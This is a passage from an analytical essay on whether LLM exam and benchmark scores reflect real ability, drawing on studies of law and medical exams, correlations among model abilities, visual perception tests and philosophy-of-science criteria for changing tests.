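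"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" goes too far in concluding that high failure rates invalidate existing benchmarks. By its definition, misjudging a single poem is enough to count as potemkin understanding, but a benchmark can have more or less predictive validity. Exams also seldom test only definitions. In a law exam, students read about a dispute and decide who should win, which requires them to apply the law. The experiment does show that a correct definition was weak evidence that these models could use a concept. They defined almost every concept correctly, so their definitions could hardly distinguish the concepts they could use from the ones they couldn't.

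### Knowing a rule and applying it

All the models in that study are now old, but Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined a similar question with newer models in Korean in *KLEAR*. They first had GPT-5.4 sort 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks by how much each required applying knowledge. For 61% of them, recalling a fact or rule was enough. In the questions that required the most application, two or more rules compete and the candidate must decide which one governs the case. A high score on exams like these could therefore come mostly from memory.

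Three Korean models did worse as questions required more application. Their accuracy fell from 88.5% when the question explicitly linked the rule to the case to 60% when rules competed. But the harder questions also required more specialised knowledge, so Kim and colleagues built a fairer comparison. They listed the knowledge each original question required, then had GPT-5.5 write a new question that relied on the same knowledge but made it harder to apply. Of 1,964 candidate questions, 287 passed the checks.

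Misapplied knowledge accounted for 37.3% of the Korean models' errors on the original questions and 76.9% on the new ones. Kim and colleagues tested eight models in all, and failures persisted even when the researchers supplied the necessary knowledge with the question. This is better evidence than the definition test that models can have a rule and fail to apply it, because ignorance of the rule cannot be the only explanation.

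The study doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers started from questions that at least two of the three Korean models had got wrong and discarded any new question that a small model, GPT-5-nano, answered correctly. They also had no human candidates for comparison, and law students probably lose marks most often by misapplying a rule they know.

*Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) compares eight language models with the records of 18,066 students who worked on 4,118 school mathematics questions. It uses New York State's teaching standards to identify which questions are prerequisites for others, as addition is for multiplication. If a correct answer rests on real knowledge, the same learner should usually get the prerequisites right too. The students had got all the prerequisites right for 72.7% of their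 correct answers. The best model had done so for 48.2% of its correct answers, although its overall accuracy was 92.5% and the students' was 79.6%.

Requiring every prerequisite to be correct exaggerates the difference. A question has 16 prerequisites on average, and one wrong answer is enough to fail the requirement. The students had attempted only some of the questions, so if Cui and colleagues counted only the prerequisites a student had attempted, the students had fewer chances to make a mistake. The average share of prerequisites answered correctly is a fairer measure.

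| | All questions correct | Prerequisites correct, given a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-80B | 92.5% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 86.2% |

When a student answers a question correctly, we can raise our estimate of how well they know the prerequisites by 14 percentage points, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the increase is less than one point. As the argument about exams predicts, a correct answer is much weaker evidence of other knowledge in the model than in a person.

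The gap between students and models could also come from flaws in the data. The students answered the questions in Chinese, while the models answered an English translation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 84% is a surprisingly low score on school mathematics, and some of the errors may come from garbled translations or faulty marking. Such errors fall at random, so they would make success on one question useless for predicting success on another, whatever the model knew. An LLM also assigned the concepts to the questions, and it was right for only 79.3% of the questions the researchers checked. The gap persisted in the checked questions, but that does not rule out translation errors as the cause. Someone could look for these errors by reading the school questions that Claude got wrong.

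### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known professional exam result comes from GPT-4, a model that developers have long since surpassed. When OpenAI released it in March 2023, the company reported that it had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practise. GPT-4 scored about 298 out of 400, and according to Tech Brew (2024), 297 was enough to pass in every jurisdiction that used the exam.

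In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) traced the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% to results from the February bar exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, so they are easier to outscore. Martínez also estimated GPT-4's rank among more suitable groups of test-takers.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
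|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sitting in July | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People sitting for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 reject Martínez's conclusion. He reproduced their multiple-choice score but questioned how they had marked the essays, so GPT-4's true essay rank may differ from those reported so far.

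Even if the dispute over GPT-4's rank were settled, we would not know whether it could do a lawyer's work. Martínez doubts that the exam is a good guide even for people. It tests general principles that are not the law of any particular state, and a lawyer's work isn't answering multiple-choice questions. People also take it without books, while a model trained on a huge body of text in effect has its books with it. In his figures, GPT-4 did much worse on the essays than on the multiple-choice questions, which is one hint about its practical ability, since writing a reasoned argument is closer to legal work. It also rose by 80 percentile points over its predecessor on the bar exam, by 40 on the law school admission test, and not at all on the writing section of a test for graduate school. We would expect a person who had become a much better lawyer to improve more evenly across these tests.

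Later models have done better on exams, but their marks may fall when the same questions are reworded. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) estimates that 13.8% of MMLU questions are contaminated, meaning that they were likely in the models' training data. Changing only the wording of questions cut the accuracy of six models by 7 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. A lawyer who knows a rule should be able to answer a reworded question about it. But a loss of 7 points leaves most of a high score intact, so familiar wording cannot be the main source of the models' marks in general, though it may account for a large part of their marks in law.

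### Medical knowledge and real patients

Unlike law, medicine has a large randomised experiment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in situations such as having a sudden severe headache, choose what to do, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action in each, on a scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants could consult one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly internet searches.

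When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone identified the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants with a model did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

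The conversations show that participants often gave the models too little information and then failed to pick out the good suggestions. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the whole scenario, but only 65.7% of the time when a participant described it. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists were hardly more accurate. Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the study, told Science News that the AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it.

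The experiment tested pairs of one person and one model, and the person gave the final answer, so the results do not show that the models lacked medical knowledge. They also do not show how much of the drop in performance was due to the models, because no participant consulted a human doctor through the same chat window. A doctor might also have struggled with patients who left out many of their symptoms.

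The results still reveal weaknesses in the models themselves. Doctors know that patients leave things out, so they ask questions. A model that waits for the patient to mention the relevant symptom lacks part of a doctor's skill, and a written exam cannot detect this because each question already contains the facts the candidate needs. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but a model sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Giving such different advice in response to similar messages is a fault in the model. Even when the models received all the facts they needed directly, they chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, though they could almost always name a condition that fitted the symptoms.

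Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions matched to the ten scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark taken from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results. However, some exam scores are based on only a few questions (6 for tinnitus and 10 for bleeding around the brain), and scores that noisy would hide all but a strong correlation, so the users' low scores are more convincing than the missing correlation.

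People with medical training seem to get more out of a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 68 students diagnosed cases of rheumatic disease. Those with access to an LLM ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. This suggests that the models have the knowledge their exam marks imply and that a user with medical training can draw on it. Results with qualified doctors are less clear. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* notes that advanced models match or beat trained physicians on kidney specialists' board exams, but that early trials have produced conflicting results on whether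 access to a model makes clinicians' diagnoses more accurate.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and systems designed to take medical histories may now do it better. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to up to six. The study, which Google's parent company paid for, is evidence that a chatbot can question patients without obvious danger. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that a chatbot does this as well as a doctor.

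### Puzzles and everyday tasks

In people, pattern puzzles such as Raven's matrices predict performance on a wide range of other tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that such puzzles do not predict LLMs' performance in the same way. They compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, abstract visual puzzles that grew out of Chollet's work, with their rankings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Models that scored higher on the puzzles did not necessarily rank higher with users. The puzzle scores also did not match the models' rankings on question answering, extracting names from text, and programming.

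They conclude that developers should measure how broadly and reliably a model performs rather than try to measure its intelligence. That may be good advice, but the comparison is a poor test of whether puzzles predict useful work. Users vote for a pleasant style as well as a correct answer. The other three measures are themselves benchmarks, and a disagreement between two benchmarks shows only that at least one is a poor guide to the other.

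### From competition problems to open problems

Mathematics is the best case for taking exam results seriously, although there were good reasons to expect it to be a poor one. A competition problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in an hour or two with a limited stock of techniques. A research problem may take years, and nobody knows in advance whether existing methods are enough. Developers also had decades of past competition papers to train on. The University of Sydney (2026) made a general form of this argument in an article about Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many fields. The best score was 38.3% when the article appeared in January, and it has since risen far beyond that. The article compared developers to students cramming, and argued that people who study for a test gain understanding, whereas a model trained for a test only gets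 better at that test.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had performed at silver-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a gold-medal result, with their systems solving five of the six problems. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues counted such medals as evidence of general intelligence, but did not claim that AI had yet made revolutionary discoveries. The same year, Liam Price solved the Erdős problem with ChatGPT, and by December models had solved major open problems.

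This is evidence against the claim that training for a test improves only performance on that test. If the medals had reflected only familiarity with competition problems, we would not expect machines to have solved problems that nobody had solved before so soon afterward.

It is less clear that the competition predicted the research. The models that proved open problems were not the ones that had won medals. Developers had continued training in between, which may have added abilities the medal winners lacked. A medal could have been evidence that the winning model could do research, or only that its developers had a method that would soon produce a model that could. The order of events supports the second interpretation but provides little evidence about the first.

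A defender of the exam can answer that we read human medals in the same way. We take an 18-year-old's gold medal as a sign that they are likely to be able to do research after some years of university, not that they can do it already, and those years are later training too. This is a fair answer, but the human inference rests on comparing people. Many pupils go to university with and without medals, and we can see which of them become mathematicians. For machines, we mostly have a single history in which everything improved together. Scores in translation and law also rose before the great proofs, so going by dates alone, we could have used them to predict the proofs as well as we could have used the olympiad.

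To help determine whether the medal-winning models of 2025 could already do research mathematics, researchers could give them the problems that the models of 2026 solved, with the same tools and computing time. If the older models sometimes succeeded, they already had the ability and the medals were a sign of it. If they never did, later training supplied it. The experiment should also count failures. An olympiad score covers all six problems, but news of a proof does not include how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve, so the proofs show that models can do research mathematics but not how reliably.

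Mathematics may also be unusual. Proving things is a large part of a mathematician's work, so a competition problem is a small sample of the job. Answering a multiple-choice question about pneumonia is a different activity from talking to a worried patient. Competitions don't test the choice of which questions are worth asking, and this may seem the most important part to someone who, like the mathematician Terence Tao, separates cleverness from intelligence. But developers can use the same training method for competition problems and research problems, because a computer can often check the results of both. If this is why discoveries followed the medals, high marks should be an early sign of practical ability in programming, where software tests can check much of the work. They should be a much less reliable sign of ability in taking a medical history, where the outcome may take weeks to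 appear and depends on what the patient decides to mention.

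## Do abilities in fact correlate across machines?

In her 2026 Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that one kind of skill can often predict similar skills in people but not in AI. "Jagged intelligence" is a popular name for excelling at some problems while failing surprisingly at others much like them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has similarly complained that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

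One of Mitchell's examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis whatever their size, yet every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals. Another example is a neural network that learned to recognise skin cancer in photographs. It was accurate, but its answers depended partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, because photographs of malignant growths often contained one. Removing the rulers would presumably lower its accuracy but would make no difference to a dermatologist.

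Researchers can test Mitchell's claim by comparing models to see whether those that do well on one task also do well on others. They can also take a single model that performs like an expert on one task and see whether it does as well as ordinary people on the rest. The two tests give different answers, though people often treat them as the same question.

### Better models are better at most things

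Researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then look for a general factor as Spearman did. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply factor analysis to LLMs, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did the same with a much larger sample, and Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis to predict how models would do on new tasks. Kearns (2025) describes both of these studies and adds another in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Krakauer and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* cover more recent models.

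| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Average correlation of 0.56; three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Average correlation of 0.73; a general factor with 66% of the variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | A first component with about 80% of the variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Average correlation of 0.64 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | A single factor with 75% of the variance |
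| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | A first component with 90% of the variance |

The correlations are at least as strong as those among human abilities. In people, the first dimension usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance. The percentages in the table are not strictly comparable with one another, because some come from factor analysis and some from principal components, but they all support the same conclusion.

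Mitchell's claim is about similar skills, where the evidence against it is especially direct. Burnell and colleagues had a cognitive scientist label each task with the ability it mainly required, and tasks with the same label generally had the strongest correlations. Two of the tasks Kearns examined require looking up details in a list, one of penguins and the other of coloured objects. Their scores correlated at 0.93, so a model's score on one could be predicted very well from its score on the other. The weakest correlation, 0.11, was between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars.

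Ruan and colleagues summarised each model's benchmark scores with three principal components, used weaker models to estimate how those components related to performance on complex tasks, and then predicted how stronger models would perform. Researchers had thought that models became able to do some of these tasks suddenly and unpredictably at a certain size. According to Kearns, the predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or training compute.

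The studies found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting the next word (−0.50), so developers can apparently improve one ability while making another worse. But the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where psychologists usually want at least 0.90, and the researchers estimated 81 loadings from only 29 models. In the sample of 156 models, one factor was enough, and all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on it. Kearns used narrower tasks and found support for five factors.

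All these samples consist of LLMs, which developers build for general use. Much of the correlation would probably disappear if the samples also included chess engines, route planners and programs that read postcodes, each of which excels at one task and cannot attempt the others. So there is good evidence of a positive manifold among LLMs, but no evidence of one among machines in general. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of other abilities for a system of unknown design than for an LLM.

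### Size, date and training

Among children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary, arithmetic skill and shoe size would all correlate, mainly because all three increase with age. Language models are an extreme case of the same problem, because developers try to make each new model better than the last at everything.

Krakauer therefore removed the effect of release date. His 19 models range from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to reasoning models released after September 2024, and date alone accounted for 47 to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and used only how far each model scored above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations remained positive, with an average of 0.71, so a model that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others.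 A straight line may not remove the whole trend, since progress sped up in 2024, but the first component's share was also 77% among seven models released within six months of one another.

Another possible cause is model size, which is the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If 19 tasks all correlated at 0.48, their first component would account for about half of the variance, similar to the figure for people.

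The thesis argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflects model size, but its own figures support the weaker claim that size explains part of the correlation between tasks. Size accounted for 12 to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. If size alone linked two tasks, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with size, by the same rule that Spearman applied to g loadings. Even if size accounted for 52% of the variance on every task, the correlations would be √0.52 × √0.52 = 0.52, below the observed average of 0.64. Size mattered more among the older models that Burnell and colleagues studied. It correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning, so it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.36 between the two, compared with the observed 0.51.

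Size and general ability may also not be rival explanations of the correlations. If larger networks learn more general methods, then size is how models come to have general ability, and a researcher who controls for size removes part of what they wanted to measure. If larger networks merely store more facts about every subject, they would still do better on every benchmark, and the correlations could look the same. Researchers cannot use factor analysis to distinguish these two possibilities, just as they could not use it to distinguish Spearman's single capacity from Thomson's many small ones.

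Krakauer mentions training data as a further cause, because developers train their models on much the same internet text. Shared text can't produce a correlation by itself, since a correlation depends on differences between models. But some developers collect more text than others, or clean it better. Because ordinary web text covers law, medicine and chemistry together, a developer that improves its data for one subject will usually improve it for the rest.

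A more troubling explanation is that laboratories deliberately prepare for the same well-known benchmarks. One that prepares thoroughly for the mathematics benchmark probably prepares for the programming benchmark too, so scores would correlate even if the underlying abilities did not. Tests that developers are unlikely to have prepared for can help check this explanation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* adapted three psychological tests for ten models, and a model's average score on them correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 ordinary benchmarks. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.97, but even 0.5 would be hard to explain by preparation alone.

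Why abilities correlate matters most when a developer builds a model in an unusual way. If abilities go together because developers train large networks on text about all kinds of subjects, a small model trained almost entirely on mathematics could score very well in mathematics without being good at much else. Anyone who used the correlations among general-purpose models to infer its other abilities from its mathematics score would overrate them.

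### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer thinks the general factor among models rose and then fell. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released in the following six months, and 64% among those released later. He attributes the fall to specialisation. Until 2024 every laboratory built its models in much the same way, by training a bigger network on more text. Then some began training models to reason at length before answering, and others concentrated on code or tool use.

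The 64% comes from four models. As a check, Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark at random, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component of the shuffled scores reached 64% about one time in twenty, and with only four models chance would produce that figure more often. When he added models one at a time in order of release, the first component stayed above 90% throughout and ended at 93%. He acknowledges that this cumulative figure can hide a recent change, because the weak early models keep the correlations high.

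A fall could also occur because recent models all score close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks. Correlations shrink when scores vary less, as they did for the undergraduates who took the SAT and Raven's matrices. Specialisation is plausible, but the data are too limited to show it. An analysis published in 2026 found a share of 75% among 156 models, which doesn't look like a collapse.

Krakauer also reports that models trade one ability off against another. After he removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between what remained were negative, and their average was −0.24. But the subtraction would produce this result even if no trade-offs existed. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in the first component, so removing it amounts to subtracting each model's own average from its scores. The five remainders for a model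 must then add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. If the remainders vary equally, their correlations must average

−1/(5 − 1) = −0.25

The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with PhD-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with programming (0.53). Models seem to have some narrower groups of abilities beneath the general factor, as people do.

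### Why Ilić and Gignac speak of achievement

Ilić and Gignac had the largest sample with near-copies removed. They started with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and kept 591. Their benchmarks had an average loading of 0.81 on the general factor, and squaring that gives the 66% in the table. If these figures came from people, a psychologist would say that the tests measured general intelligence. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "achievement" for what the models have.

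The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is the knowledge and skills a person has already acquired. In people, tests of the two correlate but remain distinguishable, so a psychologist can check whether someone with a high score reasons well or has simply learned a lot. Ilić and Gignac sorted their 12 benchmarks into categories taken from research on people, including fluid reasoning, but the models' scores did not group into those categories. They found a general factor, a second factor that mixed reading and writing with subject knowledge, and little evidence of fluid intelligence. The highest-scoring models may therefore simply have learned the most.

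This calls for caution about the evidence, but it doesn't prove that the models could not reason. Benchmarks that mix knowledge with reasoning would fail to separate the two even in a model that had both. The sample also dates from March 2024. Models have since proved open problems in mathematics, which they could not have done by repeating solutions they had learned. To show whether a separate fluid factor exists among current models, researchers would need a test battery with many unfamiliar problems.

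Nearly all the benchmarks in these studies also consist of written questions, a much narrower range than Spearman's mix of school subjects, music and pitch. If every test depends on reading, skill with text may account for part of the general factor.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* gave ten models three tests, each in a written version and a version with images: Raven's matrices, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without warning. On the written versions, the leading models matched or beat small groups of people, but models generally did worse with images. People did better with images on Raven's matrices, averaging 81%, compared with 43% on the written multiple-choice version. In the search for tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on one version with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description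 of the same scene. The description contained no new information, so the model could evidently do the task but had trouble reading the picture.

Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices also had almost no correlation with the average on ordinary benchmarks (0.09), but with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. A true correlation near zero would be remarkable, because Raven's matrices are among the best indicators of general ability in people.

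### From expert level to everyday tasks

Even if abilities correlated perfectly across models, we would not know whether a model that does mathematics like an expert can count the mugs on a table as well as an ordinary person. Such a correlation only reflects how models compare with one another, as in the invented law exam.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tested the everyday end of the range with 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model sees a picture and has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Other questions involve simple arithmetic, following instructions or spotting a false assumption. The questions come in families of four. Each family has one original question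 and three variations with different wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, each of them succeeded at least once in every family of questions. But when the models had to be right across repeated tries and variations, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Some smaller and faster models were far less reliable, and one scored only 18.6%.

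Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helped a lot on questions about text and symbols but far less on questions about pictures. This is what one would expect if the model had misread the picture, since more reasoning would not correct that mistake.

Random mistakes would produce much of the drop from 97% to 86%. Someone who randomly gets 3% of questions wrong will get four in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and people also miscount mugs sometimes. The consistency score therefore adds less information to the single-try score than the gap between them suggests. It still matters for unsupervised work, because with a 3% chance of error at each step, a model would go wrong on a task with 50 easy steps about four times in five.

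The choice of questions also makes the models look worse than they would on a fair sample of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models available in May and June 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they wanted failures that people would find absurd. One could assemble a similar exam for people out of optical illusions and trick questions, and a low score on it would not show that people were bad at seeing. The exam shows that leading models still make elementary mistakes, but not how often they make them in ordinary use.

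Even so, it is evidence for part of Mitchell's claim. A model that can solve research problems in mathematics but sometimes miscounts mugs has a combination of abilities that hardly any person has. Models that answered one variation of a question correctly sometimes failed the next, as with the kiwis. The results of Cui and colleagues in school mathematics also support this part of the claim. So although models that are better at one skill tend to be better at similar skills, one correct answer from a model can be a poor guide to its next, and expert work in one field doesn't guarantee ordinary competence in another.

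### Is the gap closing?

On written questions, the gap has mostly closed for the leading models. Errors outside visual perception make up about a quarter of the mistakes on Kelly and colleagues' exam, so text questions account for at most that share, and the best models make few mistakes overall. All five top models also did well on questions that models from earlier in the year had failed. This shows less progress than it may seem to, because a model that gets a question wrong once in four tries may still get it right most of the time. Even the original five models would have scored well above zero on a second attempt.

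With images, whether abilities correlate depends on the task. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions in seven categories, each checked to make sure that people could solve it. Even with three tries at each question, the best of eight models solved only 65.6%. The benchmark favours people by design, because it excludes questions that people could not solve but not those that the models could not solve. Even so, a model that could see as well as a person should score much higher than 65.6%, and the leading models show no such shortfall on written questions of comparable difficulty.

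Models do better than people on some spatial tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) has questions about how objects are arranged in a scene after something has moved. On questions about which object was closer or further to the left, people were right 87.2% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 89.5%. On questions about whether objects lay within a certain distance, people were right 71.3% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 85.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 80.6%. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different sets of questions. Human mistakes came mostly from failing to update the scene. People were right on 84% of the questions whose answer stayed the same after the movement, but on 68.5% of those whose answer changed.

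The two benchmarks, which appeared in the same month, seem to conflict only if sight is a single ability that a model either has or lacks. Sight is nearly a single ability in people, at least for everyday purposes, so someone who can judge which of two chairs is nearer can be trusted to count them. A model that beats people at judging distances may still miscount, so a developer who needs it to count will have to test it on counting.

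## When is changing the criteria justified, and when is it an evasion?

Whenever a machine succeeds at one task, a critic can point to another that it still fails. A model that judges distances better than people may miscount the coffee mugs in a picture, and if next year's model counts them perfectly, the critic can find another gap. Each of these objections may be true. But if the critic can keep raising new ones forever, no result could change the critic's view, which is a good reason to distrust it.

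### The charge that nothing could count

In their commentary in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues criticise sceptics who concede each success and then predict that machines will fail at the next task. They write that such hypotheses are "not compelling scientific theories, but a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". If every pass proves only that the test was bad, then tests could never show whether machines are intelligent, and the sceptics should not have proposed any.

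In *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, November 2025), Deni Ellis Béchard recalls a friend's suggestion that people from 1995 would call today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman. Chess was treated as a test of thinking until Deep Blue won, and then it suddenly mattered less. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the result barely made the news. Researchers had meanwhile adopted the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that can learn and act across many domains as a person can. Béchard mocks the added demands that machines write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market, as if these were requirements for being human. He cites Hofstadter, who attributes the AI effect to a wish to keep human beings special.

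Money can depend on the criteria for AGI. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, Microsoft keeps certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and an expert panel has to verify the declaration. If the experts could always add another task that machines cannot do, they might never verify it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the charge in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "Stochastic parrot" is a dismissive term for an LLM, coined in 2021, and the Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson was mocking people who still call LLMs parrots, but many readers missed the irony and accused him of belittling the models.

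Critics say that people have also changed the criteria to make them easier to meet. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, argues that people have redefined AGI as economic usefulness or high benchmark scores, dropping the generality the term originally stood for. The complaint about benchmarks is fair. The economic definition is older than the paper suggests, since the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 that human-level AI would have to be able to automate most of the work people do for pay.

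Defenders of machine intelligence, like perpetual sceptics, can make their view impossible to refute. Chen and colleagues don't require a machine to be perfect or to act on its own initiative, and both allowances are reasonable. But if a defender answers every failure by saying that people make mistakes too, no failure can count as evidence against machine intelligence.

### What makes a revision ad hoc

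The philosopher Karl Popper thought that we learn nothing about the world from a theory that fits every possible observation. His example was the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory, which traced human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. If a man pushes a child into the water to drown it, the theory's explanation is that he needed to prove he dared to commit a crime. If another man risks his life to save the child, the explanation is that he needed to prove he dared to attempt the rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that the theory ruled out.

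Defenders of a theory can always rescue it from a contrary result by adding an assumption. Popper accepted such additions only if they left the theory at least as easy to refute as before. A revision that saves the theory but makes no new testable prediction is ad hoc.

Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague in London, thought this judged single revisions too strictly, because good scientists often keep a promising theory despite many awkward results. He proposed judging a whole series of revisions instead. A series is progressive if the revisions predict new facts and observation confirms at least some of them. It is degenerating if each revision only accommodates failures that have already occurred.

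In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated that planet's position. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of it. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet closer to the Sun that he called Vulcan, but astronomers searched for it and never found it. Neither assumption was ad hoc when he made it, because each gave astronomers a place to look. The Vulcan assumption would have become ad hoc if its defenders had then claimed that the planet was invisible.

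After a computer wins at chess, a critic might say that it won by fast search and will therefore be useless at tasks where fast search doesn't help. We can test that prediction by giving the computer such tasks. A critic who says only that the computer "wasn't really thinking" has made no prediction that anyone could check.

Probability theory sets a further limit on what a critic can consistently say. Before a test, the estimated chance that a machine is able must satisfy

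P(able) = P(pass) × P(able | pass) + P(fail) × P(able | fail)

The critic's estimate before the test is therefore an average of the two estimates they would hold after it, weighted by how likely each result is. If a failure would lower the estimate, a pass has to raise it. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine has general ability, is 95% sure that it will fail a certain test, and would lower the 10% to 8% if it did. Then

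0.10 = 0.05 × P(able | pass) + 0.95 × 0.08

and P(able | pass) comes to 0.48. The more confidently someone predicts a failure that they would have counted against the machine, the more a pass should change their mind. They can avoid this by saying beforehand that the test is worthless, but then a failure would have meant nothing either.

The 48% estimate applies to a critic who knows only that the machine passed. If they then learn that it had seen the answers, or that it passed by a method that works for nothing else, they may lower the estimate again, even below 10%. Looking into how a machine passed is therefore legitimate. Critics are evading the result when they skip that step and treat the pass itself as showing that the test was bad.

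### Five checks

Popper and Lakatos were not writing about tests for machines, and no established standard exists for revising one. The following checks are a synthesis made here, from their ideas, the rule about averages and the evidence on how tests work. A revision is more likely to be justified if

1. someone gave the reason for it before the result;
2. the reason does not depend on who passed;
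3. it predicts a specific failure that could turn out to be absent;
4. the person who makes it discounts odd failures as readily as successes;
5. it says what the pass does show.

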